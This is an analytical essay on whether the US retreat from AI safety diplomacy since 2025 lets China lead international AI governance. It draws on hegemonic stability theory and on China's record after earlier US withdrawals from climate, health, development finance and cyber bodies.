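# Whether a US retreat from AI safety leadership lets China lead international AI governance

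## What it means to lead international AI governance, and what a vacuum is

In 2023 and 2024 the United States supplied much of the early international effort on the safety of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Since January 2025 its government has dropped a large part of that agenda. China has meanwhile proposed global rules for AI and founded an intergovernmental body in Shanghai, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Whether the American retreat lets China lead is partly a question of fact, but it also depends on what a leader in world politics does and whether one is needed. Economists and political scientists have argued about this since the 1970s, mostly in relation to trade and money, and their concepts apply to AI with some adjustment.

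People use "leading" for at least three activities. The first is convening states: a government invites the others, shapes the agenda and gets a text signed, as Britain did at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The second is setting rules that governments or companies elsewhere come to follow, as the European Union aims to do with its AI Act. The third is safety coordination, meaning joint work on severe risks from advanced AI, such as shared tests, incident notices and common limits. It has to involve the states and companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which links government-backed bodies that test advanced models, was an attempt at it. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) compares fifteen international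 AI instruments and institutions and lists a different lead for each of these examples: Britain for the summit, the EU for the Act and the United States for the network.

A government can therefore be prominent in one activity and absent from another. It needs diplomats and a modest budget to convene talks, but it can coordinate on safety only if whoever holds the models takes part. Spreading access to AI is also separate from safety coordination, because a state can do it generously without discussing severe risks with anyone.

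A leadership vacuum exists when the state that coordinated international work on an issue stops doing so and nobody takes over. If the US leaves but other governments keep running joint tests of frontier models, it has retreated without leaving a vacuum. There can also be a vacuum in one task but not another. For example, governments could hold more summits in a year when nobody tests frontier models jointly.

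### Who pays for public goods

The classic argument for expecting trouble when a leading state withdraws comes from the economist Charles Kindleberger. In *The World in Depression* (1973), he asked why the slump of 1929 went so deep and lasted so long. Eichengreen and DeLong's *New preface to Charles Kindleberger, The World in Depression 1929-1939* quotes his answer, which is that no country took responsibility for the system as a whole. Some country had to keep its market open to goods that others were desperate to sell, make long-term loans abroad when business was bad, and provide cash in a panic. Britain had stabilized the world economy until 1913 but no longer had the means, and the United States, which did, failed to take on the job.

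Stability of this kind is a public good, meaning that everyone benefits from it and nobody can exclude those who did not contribute. In *The Kindleberger Trap* (2017), Joseph Nye, a Harvard political scientist and former US defense official, explained why providing it falls to large states. A small country has little reason to contribute because its share barely affects whether it enjoys the good, while a large country can see the effect of what it contributes. When the largest powers hold back, the world gets too little of the good. The trap Nye described, just before Donald Trump first took office, was a China that "seems too weak rather than too strong" and might take the benefits of an order it had not created while contributing little. He found China's record mixed, since it was by then the second-largest funder of UN peacekeeping but had also rejected an international tribunal's ruling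 on its claims in the South China Sea.

*China's Global Governance Challenge and Domestic Reforms* (Chen, 2017) describes an established power that still had superior means but refused the responsibility, and a rising power that was eager for a larger role but lacked the capability. This reverses the roles in Kindleberger's sentence, where the old leader was unable to lead and the new one was unwilling. If Chen's description also fits AI, China's eagerness to lead is little evidence that it can.

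Kindleberger thought a leadership vacuum could end without a dominant state. In 1973 he named three good outcomes. The United States could revive its leadership, Europe could take over, or governments could cede economic sovereignty to international institutions. He thought the last was the most attractive and perhaps the least likely. He also named three bad outcomes. The United States and Europe could compete for the lead, one could be unable to lead and the other unwilling, or each could keep a veto while neither pursued a positive program. With China in Europe's place, these six outcomes cover most of the ways the present case could turn out.

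### A worked example

Suppose a shared system for testing frontier models costs 10 a year and is worth, in the same units, 12 to the United States, 7 to China, 5 to the European Union and 2 to Britain. These figures are invented. The table shows each party's gain after its payment.

| Arrangement | United States | China | European Union | Britain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US pays 10, results open to all | 2 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 16 |
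| Nobody pays, no system | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| China pays 6 and the EU 4, results open to all | 12 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 16 |
| China pays 5, the EU 4 and Britain 1, results for payers only | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

While the United States takes part, it funds the system alone, because it spends 10 to get 12, and the others benefit without contributing. Once it stops, no single state will replace it, because China would spend 10 to get 7, the EU 10 to get 5, and Britain 10 to get 2. If each decides by itself, the system closes, even though it costs 10 and is worth 14 to the three together.

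China and the EU could rescue the tests. Together they value them at 12, against a cost of 10, so both gain if China pays more than 5 but less than 7 and the EU pays the rest. Neither can fund the tests with Britain alone, because China and Britain together value them at only 9, and the EU and Britain at only 7. Since the tests need both China and the EU, each has a reason to hold out for a better split. Their joint surplus is only 2, and a quarrel over the shares, or over whose laboratory runs the tests, could easily eliminate it.

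Washington's reason for stopping also matters. If it still values the tests at 12, it is gambling that the others will step in. It gains 12 instead of 2 if they do, and loses its 2 if they don't. In that case, Beijing and Brussels may wait for it to come back. But if a new American government values the tests at less than 10, it will not come back even if they wait.

All this assumes that nobody can exclude a state that does not pay. But organizers can restrict test results to members, which they could not do with a stable climate. Britain, which previously benefited without paying, will now pay up to 2 for a seat. The United States gets nothing while it stays outside, so any fee below 12 gives it a reason to return. This gives leverage to whoever controls admission. Exclusion is also wasteful, because the total gain falls from 16 to 4 without the United States, even though letting American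 officials read the results would have cost nothing.

Exclusion has limits, because non-members are also safer if the tests prevent an accident that would have crossed borders. The values of 7, 5 and 2 also depend on the system being able to test the models that matter. Suppose that many of those models are American, that the companies stay out along with their government, and that their absence halves the value of the tests to everyone else. China, the EU and Britain then value the system at 3.5, 2.5 and 1, a total of 7, so no coalition will spend 10 on it. Safety coordination differs from peacekeeping or foreign aid mainly because a state that leaves takes away part of what the others were paying for.

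### Cooperation without a dominant state

Kindleberger's argument grew into the theory of hegemonic stability. A hegemon is a state with far more power than others. *The demand for international regimes* (Keohane, 1982) describes the theory as the view that strong regimes develop more easily when power is concentrated in one dominant state. A regime here is the set of principles, norms, rules and decision procedures on which governments' expectations converge in some area.

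Keohane (1984), in *After Hegemony*, granted that American dominance had helped create the postwar economic regimes but denied that they had to decay along with it. He argued that governments find it easier to maintain a regime than to create one. They can also create one without a hegemon if their shared interests are strong enough, though he did not claim that this is easy. In the testing example, China and the EU would have a better chance of taking over a system with staff and trusted methods than of designing one from scratch.

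Keohane's argument is less reassuring for AI than it was for trade. The postwar trade rules had been in force for over thirty-five years when he wrote. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met two months before the US administration changed in January 2025, so governments have had little time to come to value it.

Keohane also defined cooperation, and his definition applies to rivals. When each government's policies already serve the others, there is harmony and nothing to negotiate. Governments cooperate when their policies conflict or might conflict, and they adjust those policies until each regards the other's conduct as helping it toward its own goals. Under this definition, it is normal for two governments to compete over chips while talking about AI accidents.

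*The limits of hegemonic stability theory* (Snidal, 1985) challenges two assumptions the theory needs, that the issue in question is a public good and that states cannot act collectively. The first limits the range of issues the theory covers. The second is likely to be false, in which case the theory may be wrong even within that range. Snidal used simple formal models to show that a hegemon's decline can leave states better off as a group, with a preferable distribution of benefits.

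Extending the testing example shows how that can happen. Imagine a second set of tests that costs another 10 and is worth half as much to everyone: 6 to the United States, 3.5 to China, 2.5 to the EU and 1 to Britain. The total of 13 exceeds the cost, but no state will buy the tests alone, so nobody buys the second set as long as the others leave everything to the United States. If a weaker United States brings China and the EU into a common budget, the tests are worth 12 to the three together, which is more than they cost.

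But that result depends on the American 6. Without it, the rest value the extension at 7, and the extension fails. Keohane and Snidal were writing about a hegemon in decline. Their optimism applies only partly to the harder case of a state that keeps its power but withdraws its cooperation.

The historical record does not confirm the theory either. *Hegemonic Stability Theories of the International Monetary System* (Eichengreen, 1987) examined the gold standard before 1914, the unstable system between the wars, and the dollar-based Bretton Woods system after 1944. Hegemony helped explain some of the stability under Britain and in the early Bretton Woods years, but much of the evidence did not fit the theory well. In particular, negotiation among governments was central even when one country dominated.

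Barry Eichengreen also modeled why a dominant state may fail to keep order. A country that devalues its currency gains exports but damages the common system, and each country bears that damage in proportion to its size. Suppose the gain is 3 and the damage is 10. A country with a fifth of world output gains 3 and bears only 2 of the damage, so it devalues. A large country with the other four-fifths could regain its lost 3 by devaluing too, but it would bear 8 of the new damage, so it does not retaliate. If the two countries were equal in size, each would bear 5, so neither would devalue first. A large state therefore has good reason to keep the rules but little reason to punish small states that break them. The model is about exchange rates, so it applies to AI only as a warning that a state large enough to sustain common rules will not necessarily enforce them.

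### Leadership at the negotiating table

Writers on hegemony mostly treat leadership as a matter of power and payment. *Political leadership and regime formation* (Young 1991) distinguishes three kinds of leadership in negotiations to create a new institution. Structural leadership turns material power into bargaining leverage through threats and promises. Entrepreneurial leadership uses negotiating skill to frame the issue, find a formula everyone can accept, and broker the deal. Intellectual leadership supplies the ideas through which the parties understand their problem. Young thought that much of the work of building regimes happens where these kinds of leadership interact. He was writing about individuals, so applying his terms to governments stretches them somewhat.

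In the testing example, a structural leader might offer access to its market or its chips in exchange for joining. An entrepreneurial leader would find the split of 6 and 4. Intellectual leaders would already have persuaded everyone that frontier models need testing and worked out how to test them. One country doesn't have to provide all three kinds of leadership. Britain, whose money makes little difference in the example, could still broker the deal that China and the EU fail to reach alone.

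### Rival institutions

International AI governance is a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions that govern one issue with no hierarchy among them. Guey and colleagues build on an earlier inventory of more than a hundred AI institutions. The inventory showed that the field was concentrated in Europe and only weakly divided by function.

In such a field, a dissatisfied state can add an institution. *Contested multilateralism* (Morse and Keohane, 2014) calls this competitive regime creation, in which a coalition unhappy with an existing body founds a new one to challenge its rules, practices or mission. Examples in the paper include the International Renewable Energy Agency and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. The paper contrasts this with regime shifting, in which the coalition moves the issue to an existing forum. Rich countries did this with intellectual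 property when they could not get stricter patent rules through the World Intellectual Property Organization, where each country has one vote. They took the subject into the world trade talks and secured a binding agreement in 1994.

Julia Morse and Robert Keohane describe how a contest over an institution can arise. A coalition first tries to change the institution from inside and fails. If it has nowhere else to go, the status quo survives. If it has a believable alternative and nobody blocks reform, the institution adapts and the alternative becomes unnecessary. A contest can follow when the incumbents do not believe the coalition's threat to turn to the alternative, or when veto players, meaning states or officials whose interests the reform would hurt, block it.

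This sequence can happen without a vacuum. A coalition may found a rival body because it dislikes what the older ones do, even while they are working at full strength. Guey and colleagues read WAICO as competitive regime creation. If they are right, its founding alone does not show that the United States left a gap, much less that China has filled one. To fill a gap, WAICO would have to supply the coordination that stopped.

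This kind of rivalry can also do some good. According to *Contested multilateralism as credible signaling*, states gain less from cooperation while institutions compete, but this short-term loss makes the challengers' resolve believable. Incumbents who believe it may then accept an accommodation that gives everyone larger gains later.

### Six conditions for a successor

No single author sets out what a state needs to take over from a departing leader, so the following list is this reference's own synthesis.

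1. *Resources.* This comes from Kindleberger, whose Britain could no longer pay, and from Young's structural leadership. In AI the resources include computing power and skilled testers as well as money.
2. *Willingness to pay.* This is the other half of Kindleberger's sentence and the subject of Nye's trap. Payment includes restraint, since a state that proposes common limits on AI has to accept them for its own developers.
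3. *Followers.* Keohane noted that American leadership had weakened by 1984 partly because Europeans were less inclined to defer to it. On his definition, cooperation also requires partners who see the leader's policies as serving their own aims.
4. *An institution able to decide.* Keohane's work on regimes is the main source, along with Kindleberger's hope for international bodies with real authority. Guey and colleagues offer a simple gauge: one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership.
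5. *Credibility on the issue itself.* This adapts Morse and Keohane, for whom a coalition is credible if others believe it able and willing to use its alternative. It also draws on Young's intellectual leadership. On AI safety, other governments must trust the state's tests and what it discloses about its own models.
6. *No effective obstruction by the state that left.* Here the sources are Morse and Keohane's veto players and Kindleberger's fear of powers that keep a veto without a program. A departed state that holds the chips, the companies or the alliances can still make its successor's system worthless.

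Strict hegemonic theory requires one state to meet all six conditions. Keohane and Snidal's replies allow that several governments could meet them jointly, with one providing money and another trusted testers. How much each condition matters also depends on the kind of leadership. A state can host a summit with just guests and a modest budget, but it will struggle to coordinate safety among frontier AI developers if it lacks even one of the six.

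## What China did after earlier US withdrawals

China has had several chances to replace the United States as leader in other fields. It gained something in each case but did not take over the whole American role in any of them. President Donald Trump announced in 2017 and 2025 that the US would leave the Paris climate agreement, and he moved to leave the World Health Organization (WHO) in 2020 and 2025. In development finance, the US stayed in the existing institutions but delayed their reform, and China founded its own bank. The US retreat from cyber diplomacy is recent.

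### Climate

Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each government sets its own emissions target, and rich countries help poorer ones pay for cleaner energy. The first US withdrawal took effect in November 2020, and the US rejoined three months later under President Joe Biden. The second took effect in January 2026. Each time, the remaining members lost American money and an American emissions target.

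China's most visible response to the first exit was to co-chair a new forum with Canada and the European Union, which brought together climate ministers in Montreal in September 2017. Representatives of 34 governments came (Government of Canada, *Ministerial meeting on climate action co-chairs summary*, 2017). The meetings became annual, and the one in Toronto in autumn 2025, after Trump had ordered the second exit, drew 25 governments (Government of Canada, *9th Ministerial meeting on climate action*, 2025). Hosting rotates, and China's next turn is in 2027 (Government of Canada, *Minister Dabrusin joins global partners at the 10th Ministerial on Climate Action*, 2026). These meetings kept ministers talking about how to carry out the agreement, but they cannot bind anyone, and China has never convened them alone.

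In September 2015, while Barack Obama was still president, Xi Jinping pledged $3.1 billion in climate finance for developing countries, so the pledge was not a response to the American exit. Gibson, in *US government may be abandoning the global climate fight*, compares it with an American commitment of $3 billion, but the two pledges differed in who would control the money. The American money was for the Green Climate Fund, where donors and recipients share the board, while China promised its money to a fund of its own.

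China's emissions matter more than its diplomacy, because it produces roughly 30 percent of the world's carbon dioxide. Those emissions kept rising for years after 2017. In 2020 Xi promised that they would peak before 2030 and that China would be carbon neutral before 2060. In September 2025 he pledged a cut of 7 to 10 percent below the peak by 2035, though many climate analysts had asked for about 30 percent.

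Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to leadership. Shannon Gibson, who studies environmental politics, wrote in July 2025 that new leaders, including China, were filling the void. In *Will China Assume Greater Climate Leadership in Light of U.S. Retreat?*, Li Shuo of the Asia Society is more cautious. Li writes that China could be more ambitious because its emissions have leveled off several years ahead of the 2030 target and its clean energy is growing at an unprecedented rate, but that a weak economy and changed geopolitics could hold Beijing back.

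The disagreement is partly about what counts as leading. Chinese factories have made solar panels and batteries cheap almost everywhere, which lowers other countries' emissions without any treaty and earns China money. If leading also means accepting a target demanding enough to put pressure on others, China's modest 2035 target counts against it.

The US, meanwhile, can still obstruct international agreements. In October 2025 it threatened governments with tariffs and visa restrictions over a planned carbon charge on shipping, and a majority voted to postpone the decision for a year.

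### Health

The WHO has two main sources of income. Members pay dues, known as assessed contributions, which depend mostly on the size of their economies. Governments and foundations add voluntary contributions, usually for purposes they choose. Voluntary contributions made up 83 percent of revenue in 2024 and 2025, according to *The U.S. Government and the World Health Organization* (2026), a guide from the American health policy organization KFF. A country can therefore pay the most dues and still supply little of the budget.

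When Trump froze American funding for the WHO in April 2020, China responded within weeks. Xi told the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO members, that China would provide $2 billion over two years to fight the pandemic and its economic effects (Associated Press, *China announces $2 billion in virus help at WHO assembly*, 2020). The US had committed less than half as much, about $893 million, to the WHO for 2018 and 2019. But Xi did not say who would receive the Chinese money (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2020).

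Germany more than made up for the US cut in WHO funding during the pandemic. US payments fell to $672 million for 2020 and 2021, according to Reuters' *US funding to WHO fell by 25% during pandemic, document shows* (2022), yet the WHO's total budget grew. Over the same two years, German contributions rose from $359 million to more than $1.26 billion, according to the WHO, an increase about four times the size of the US cut. Cullinan (2025), in *If US Pulls Out of WHO, Will Other Member States Step Up?*, finds that China made no significant contribution to the WHO even during the pandemic. Biden reversed the withdrawal in 2021, so no country had to replace the US for long.

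The second break went further, with the US formally leaving the WHO on January 22, 2026 and ending all its funding, according to the US health department's (HHS) *Fact Sheet*. The US had paid $958 million for 2024 and 2025 and left about $260 million in dues unpaid, according to 송's Korean newspaper report, *中, 美 탈퇴한 WHO 최대 공여국 됐지만 역할 대체 어려워*. The table compares US and Chinese contributions, using Health Policy Watch's *China’s 2026 WHO Fee Could Match US Levels Today* for dues and the WHO's *Voluntary contributions by fund and by contributor, 2024* (2025) for voluntary money.

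| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Dues for 2025 | $130 million | $87.6 million |
| Dues for 2026 | $155.6 million, had it stayed | $137.8 million |
| Voluntary contributions in 2024 | $447 million | $2.5 million |

In May 2025 China pledged $500 million to the World Health Organization over five years. That is $100 million a year, about a fifth of what the US had been paying. China's mission in Geneva said the sum included the increase in China's dues, along with some voluntary money and project support, as Bernama's *CHINA PLEDGES US$500M TO WORLD HEALTH ORGANISATION OVER NEXT 5 YEARS* (2025) reported. Those dues rose by about $50 million between 2025 and 2026. If they stay at the new level for five years, the increase would account for about half the pledge. That would leave about $50 million a year for everything else, compared with American voluntary contributions of $447 million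 in 2024.

China did not initiate the increase in its dues either. Part of the increase comes from a new United Nations scale that raised China's share from 15 to 20 percent. The rest comes from a 20 percent rise in dues for all members, which China was one of only two states to oppose on the WHO's executive board, according to Health Policy Watch. The general rise alone would have brought China's 2026 dues to about $105 million.

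It is unclear how much of its pledge China has paid. Its voluntary donations remained low in 2025, according to The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026). In October 2026, the Taiwanese journalist 林 reported that there was still no public record of specific payments (*美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票*, 2026). China may still have paid part of the pledge, since its higher dues count toward the total.

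This time no country stepped in as Germany had. Germany and Britain were cutting their own aid, and the WHO reduced its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth, according to Swissinfo's *How funding cuts shook up the World Health Organization*. The US had supplied about a third of the WHO's money for health emergencies and half of its money for tuberculosis programs. KFF counts almost 3,000 jobs lost in the first half of 2025, or 22 percent of the staff. The smaller organization is more secure than it may seem from these cuts, because its director-general expects to fund 90 percent of the reduced core budget.

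Rule-making held up better than the programs. In May 2025, 124 states approved a new pandemic agreement without the US. In 2026, their negotiators were still working on an annex about how countries share dangerous pathogens and the benefits of research on them. China deserves little credit for the agreement. Kerry Cullinan writes that Chinese negotiators sided with the countries asking for fairer access to medical products but seldom made significant proposals of their own.

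Think Global Health argues that China could still gain influence without matching American money, by drawing on the support of countries in its Belt and Road investment program. In October 2026 China nominated a health official, Song Li, to lead the WHO from 2027. A former senior WHO official suggested that China might use the candidacy to obtain more senior posts, according to Reuters' *China nominates health official Song Li as WHO head*. This kind of influence can also shrink. Keaten notes in *China nominates health official to lead WHO* that Chinese nationals once led four UN organizations at the same time and now lead only one.

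China's credibility on health is weaker than its finances. Critics accused its officials of covering up early signs of the outbreak in Wuhan. According to Think Global Health, Chinese media called the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, "America's mouthpiece" when he pressed for cooperation with an investigation into the virus's origins. China will have trouble leading a global health system that depends on early warning if it resists investigation at home.

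### Development finance

China had its clearest success in international finance, a field that the United States had not left. In 2010 the members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) agreed to give China and other emerging economies more votes. The reform needed American consent, which Congress withheld until December 2015. In the meantime Xi proposed the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank to lend for roads, power lines and similar projects.

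Washington advised its allies not to join, citing doubts about the new bank's governance and environmental standards. Britain announced in March 2015 that it would join anyway, and Germany, France, Italy, Australia and South Korea soon followed. The bank opened in January 2016 with 57 founding members, without the US or Japan. The deadline for becoming a founder had encouraged the latecomers, because only founders could help write the bank's charter. They could also hope for contracts, and they argued that they could improve the bank's standards more easily from inside.

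China committed $29.8 billion of the bank's $100 billion in capital. It had to pay in only a fifth of that, about $6 billion, and the rest is a guarantee that the bank can call on if it runs into trouble. In return China received more than a quarter of the votes, which lets it block major decisions alone because they need three-quarters, much as the US can at the IMF.

The creation of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) was a contest over institutions, and it followed the sequence that Julia Morse and Robert Keohane describe. Reform inside the existing institutions stalled, and China turned to a credible alternative. This left no vacuum, because the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank kept lending. They also financed many of the AIIB's early projects jointly with it, and the banks' common effort grew. Congress approved the IMF reform six months after the founders signed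 the AIIB's charter. The timing suggests that competition may have helped, although the White House had been pressing Congress for years.

Members' support for the bank has limits. Canada joined in 2018 but suspended its dealings with it in 2023, after a Canadian executive resigned and alleged that Communist Party members dominated the bank. The bank denied the allegation.

### Cyber norms

Internet governance is a less tidy case, because China's campaign to change the rules began long before the recent American exit. *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026) traces the campaign to the 1990s, when American diplomats promoted an open internet in which companies and civil society shared in decisions with governments. Beijing distrusted that arrangement but had to accept it. At first, few countries copied China's own model, which included state censorship of foreign content.

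For years Chinese companies sold 5G networks and facial recognition systems in Asia, Africa, Latin America and Europe, often more cheaply than Western competitors. Arindrajit Basu, a researcher at Leiden University, argues that these sales gave Beijing leverage over how other countries use the technology and which standards they adopt. More recently China has tried to shape the rules directly, through UN talks and training for officials from developing countries.

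This turn began before the American retreat. The Trump administration cut the State Department's budget and staff for cyber diplomacy. In early 2026 it also left the Freedom Online Coalition, which promotes human rights online, and the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helps countries build their defenses. Basu writes that Chinese companies, academics and government-organized associations are filling the gap, but gives no figures for their spending.

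Few governments have followed China as a leader. Iran, Russia and democracies such as India and Indonesia all use shutdowns, blocking and surveillance, but Basu attributes this mainly to domestic politics. Developing countries buy Chinese products while keeping their ties with Europe and the United States. From a decade of Chinese and Russian cyber diplomacy, he concludes that developing countries are unlikely to adopt the state-controlled model wholesale, and he expects them to be similarly cautious about China's AI diplomacy. His essay treats many topics briefly and does not compare countries' votes or laws, so it is better evidence that this general tendency exists than of how strong it is.

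### The cases compared

The table applies the six conditions for a successor to China's record in each field. The ratings are this reference's own.

| Condition | Climate | Health | Development finance | Cyber norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Willingness to pay | Partial: heavy investment at home, modest targets | Weak: higher dues, few gifts | Strong: largest shareholder | Partial: equipment sales and training |
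| Followers | Partial, with Canada and the EU as co-leaders | Partial | Strong, US allies included | Weak: many buyers, few converts |
| Institution able to decide | Partial: the ministerials cannot bind anyone | Partial: a smaller WHO | Strong | Weak: scattered talks |
| Credibility on the issue | Mixed | Weak | Fairly strong | Weak among democracies |
| No effective US obstruction | Not met on shipping | Partial: unpaid dues, plans for a rival system | Met, because US lobbying failed | Unclear |

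China had the resources in all four fields, so they do not explain why its results differed. It did best in development finance, where it risked its own capital and let other states help write the rules. Its partners there also got things they wanted, including votes and loans. Leading in health would have meant paying for services that mostly benefit other countries, and China's contribution stayed small.

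The record suggests that China gains influence more readily than it replaces what the US supplied. A nomination or a co-chair's seat costs little compared with several hundred million dollars a year for disease programs. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Words Without Money* (2026), a short commentary by Jackson Owen, finds the same pattern across the UN, where Chinese diplomats praise multilateralism while Beijing withholds contributions and supports budget cuts. An analyst quoted in the Korean report suggests that Beijing may not want to take over the US role, because it puts domestic goals first and has its own channels for health aid.

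China's conduct also has a more favorable interpretation. Governments may need years to increase an aid budget, and China has had less than two since the second WHO withdrawal began, with a pledge that runs until 2030. On climate, Chinese industry may eventually do more for the common goal than American grants would have. But China would probably have built that industry under any American president, so this is weak evidence of how it responds to an American exit.

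How well international cooperation held up after a US withdrawal depended heavily on other governments. Germany covered the WHO's loss in 2020, and Canada and the EU shared the work of convening climate ministers. In 2025, European donors were also cutting budgets, and the WHO shrank. These cases fit Keohane's and Snidal's argument that a group of states can sustain cooperation without a dominant one, but they also show that the group may not be available when needed.

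### How AI differs

The four cases were chosen because the US withdrew or resisted, so they are not a representative sample. AI also differs from all of them in who controls the resources that cooperation requires. Nearly every country emits carbon and can suffer an epidemic, but only a few companies, mostly American and Chinese, build frontier AI. Germany could replace American money at the WHO because its money was just as useful, but no other government can provide American models for a joint test if their developers refuse.

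Because frontier AI has few producers, China is also more important here than it was at the WHO. Climate is the closer parallel, since China is a large source of the problem and can reduce it through its own decisions. The climate record suggests that Beijing acts when a measure also serves its industry. Limits on frontier AI might slow Chinese developers, so accepting them would require a greater sacrifice from Beijing than expanding solar power did.

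Information with military value is harder to share. Health officials struggle to agree on terms for exchanging pathogens, even though every country benefits from stopping outbreaks. An AI model that finds weaknesses in software can help defend a network or attack one, and a rival could learn what the model can do from a detailed test report. American allies that bought shares in a Chinese-led bank may refuse to send such reports to a Chinese-led body.

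AI companies also hold much of the knowledge about their models, and the developer of an unreleased model may be the only one who knows how it behaves. By contrast, outsiders can estimate a country's emissions from satellite data and energy statistics, and laboratories abroad can sequence a virus once they have a sample. American companies might keep working with foreign testers after their government stops, much as some American states have sought direct partnerships with the WHO, and this could soften the effect of a US retreat. Beijing would gain little, since China can compel its own developers to share what they know but not American ones.

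Cheap exports also have different effects in climate and AI. A Chinese solar panel cuts emissions wherever it replaces coal, even without government coordination. An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, similarly spreads access to AI, but it can also give more people dangerous capabilities.

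## What the United States built by 2024 and changed in 2025 and 2026

The United States retreated from AI safety diplomacy after January 2025, but "retreat" describes its testing of AI models less well. By May 2026 the government had agreements to examine unreleased models from five developers, up from two in 2024. A government that stops coordinating with other countries but keeps its access to models leaves less room for another country to replace it as leader than one that gives up both.

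### The position at the end of 2024

The United States took part in the Bletchley summit and the May 2024 Seoul summit, which South Korea and Britain led, but it convened neither. The Biden administration signed the Bletchley declaration, as China did, and announced the same week that it would create a US AI Safety Institute. The institute became part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. In Seoul, ten countries and the European Union, but not China, signed a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety, and US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced a plan to connect the signatories' institutes.

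American leadership was clearest on November 21, 2024, when the US hosted the founding meeting of the institutes' network in San Francisco and became its first chair. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) listed its members as Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. China was not a member. The members described themselves as technical organizations, and their mission statement did not require any of them to test a model or publish a result.

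At home, Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their training plans and safety tests to the government, but the institute relied on voluntary agreements. In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. It also worked with the British institute to test Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, a small working example of safety coordination between two governments. But the agreements left out other frontier developers and did not require anyone to tell the public about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

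The United States also supplied much of the language that other governments adopted. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) cites Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser, who said that the G7 group of rich democracies based its 2023 code of conduct largely on promises that AI companies had first made to Biden. The US introduced the first major UN General Assembly resolution on AI, which all 193 members supported, including China. It was also an early signatory of the Council of Europe's AI treaty, though it sought exemptions for private companies.

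Those exemptions show that the Biden administration wanted to influence international rules without allowing much international control over American companies. By the end of 2024 it had built a network, developed some testing methods and secured voluntary promises, but no government had accepted a common limit on frontier AI.

### The break with safety diplomacy

Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. This ended the reporting duty but left the institute and its two agreements in place.

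The diplomatic break came three weeks later, at the AI Action Summit in Paris. Vice President JD Vance criticized "hand-wringing about safety" and warned that restrictions could paralyze a promising technology. The US then refused to sign the summit's joint statement. *Why U.S. Leadership in AI Necessitates Global Collaboration* (Knight, 2025) reports that Washington barred key AI policy staff from attending, including the official who had represented the US at earlier summits, and that the Americans who did go held few bilateral meetings. Christina Knight had recently been a senior adviser at the US AI Safety Institute, so she was well placed to know, though she also had a stake in its work. The staffing restrictions and lack of meetings may matter more than the refusal to sign. The refusal is weaker evidence of a retreat from safety because the statement dealt largely with AI ethics, and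 Britain, which also refused, remained active in testing.

In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the change as a move away from using national security as a pretext for regulation. The center, which had been founded partly to work with foreign regulators, also gained the task of guarding American technology against burdensome regulation by foreign governments.

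The AI Action Plan of July 2025 extended this argument to international institutions, saying that too many of them had promoted burdensome rules or vague codes of conduct with a cultural agenda. Jakub Kraus points out that the G7 code, which grew out of American commitments, covers topics the administration dislikes, such as misinformation and diversity. The plan still included some safety work, putting CAISI in charge of evaluating models for national security risks.

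Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, took the message to the UN that September, saying the US would "totally reject" centralized control and global governance of AI by international bodies, as Axios (2025) reported. He also disputed the reason for having such rules, calling concern about existential risk (the danger that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects) an "ideological fixation", according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. This suggests that Washington had come to value common safety rules less and was not just holding out for other countries to take on the burden. If so, other governments had little to gain by waiting for it to return.

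The institutes' network met in San Diego in December 2025 and dropped the word "safety" from its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025) still lists the US as a member. The network later met in Seoul and produced a document on good practice in evaluating models, described in the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. So the one institution that the US had led continued under British coordination.

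In January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organizations, most of which dealt with climate, development or other UN work. The list did not include the AI institutes' network, but it did include the Freedom Online Coalition and the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, the two cyber bodies discussed above. The order therefore affected AI safety indirectly, by removing places where American diplomats had worked with other governments on related problems.

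A month later in New Delhi, Kratsios (2026) repeated in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* that the administration rejected global governance of AI. He argued that AI governance must be local because different peoples have different needs. When the UN opened its own dialogue on AI in Geneva in July, the administration sent a White House adviser who spoke about adoption and economic growth. Trump went further at the General Assembly in September, rejecting what he called a "globalist scheme" to control AI and comparing warnings about existential risk to those about climate change, as reported in Khaama Press' *Trump Says US Will Officially Rename AI as ‘Super Intelligence’*. He also announced that government documents would use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

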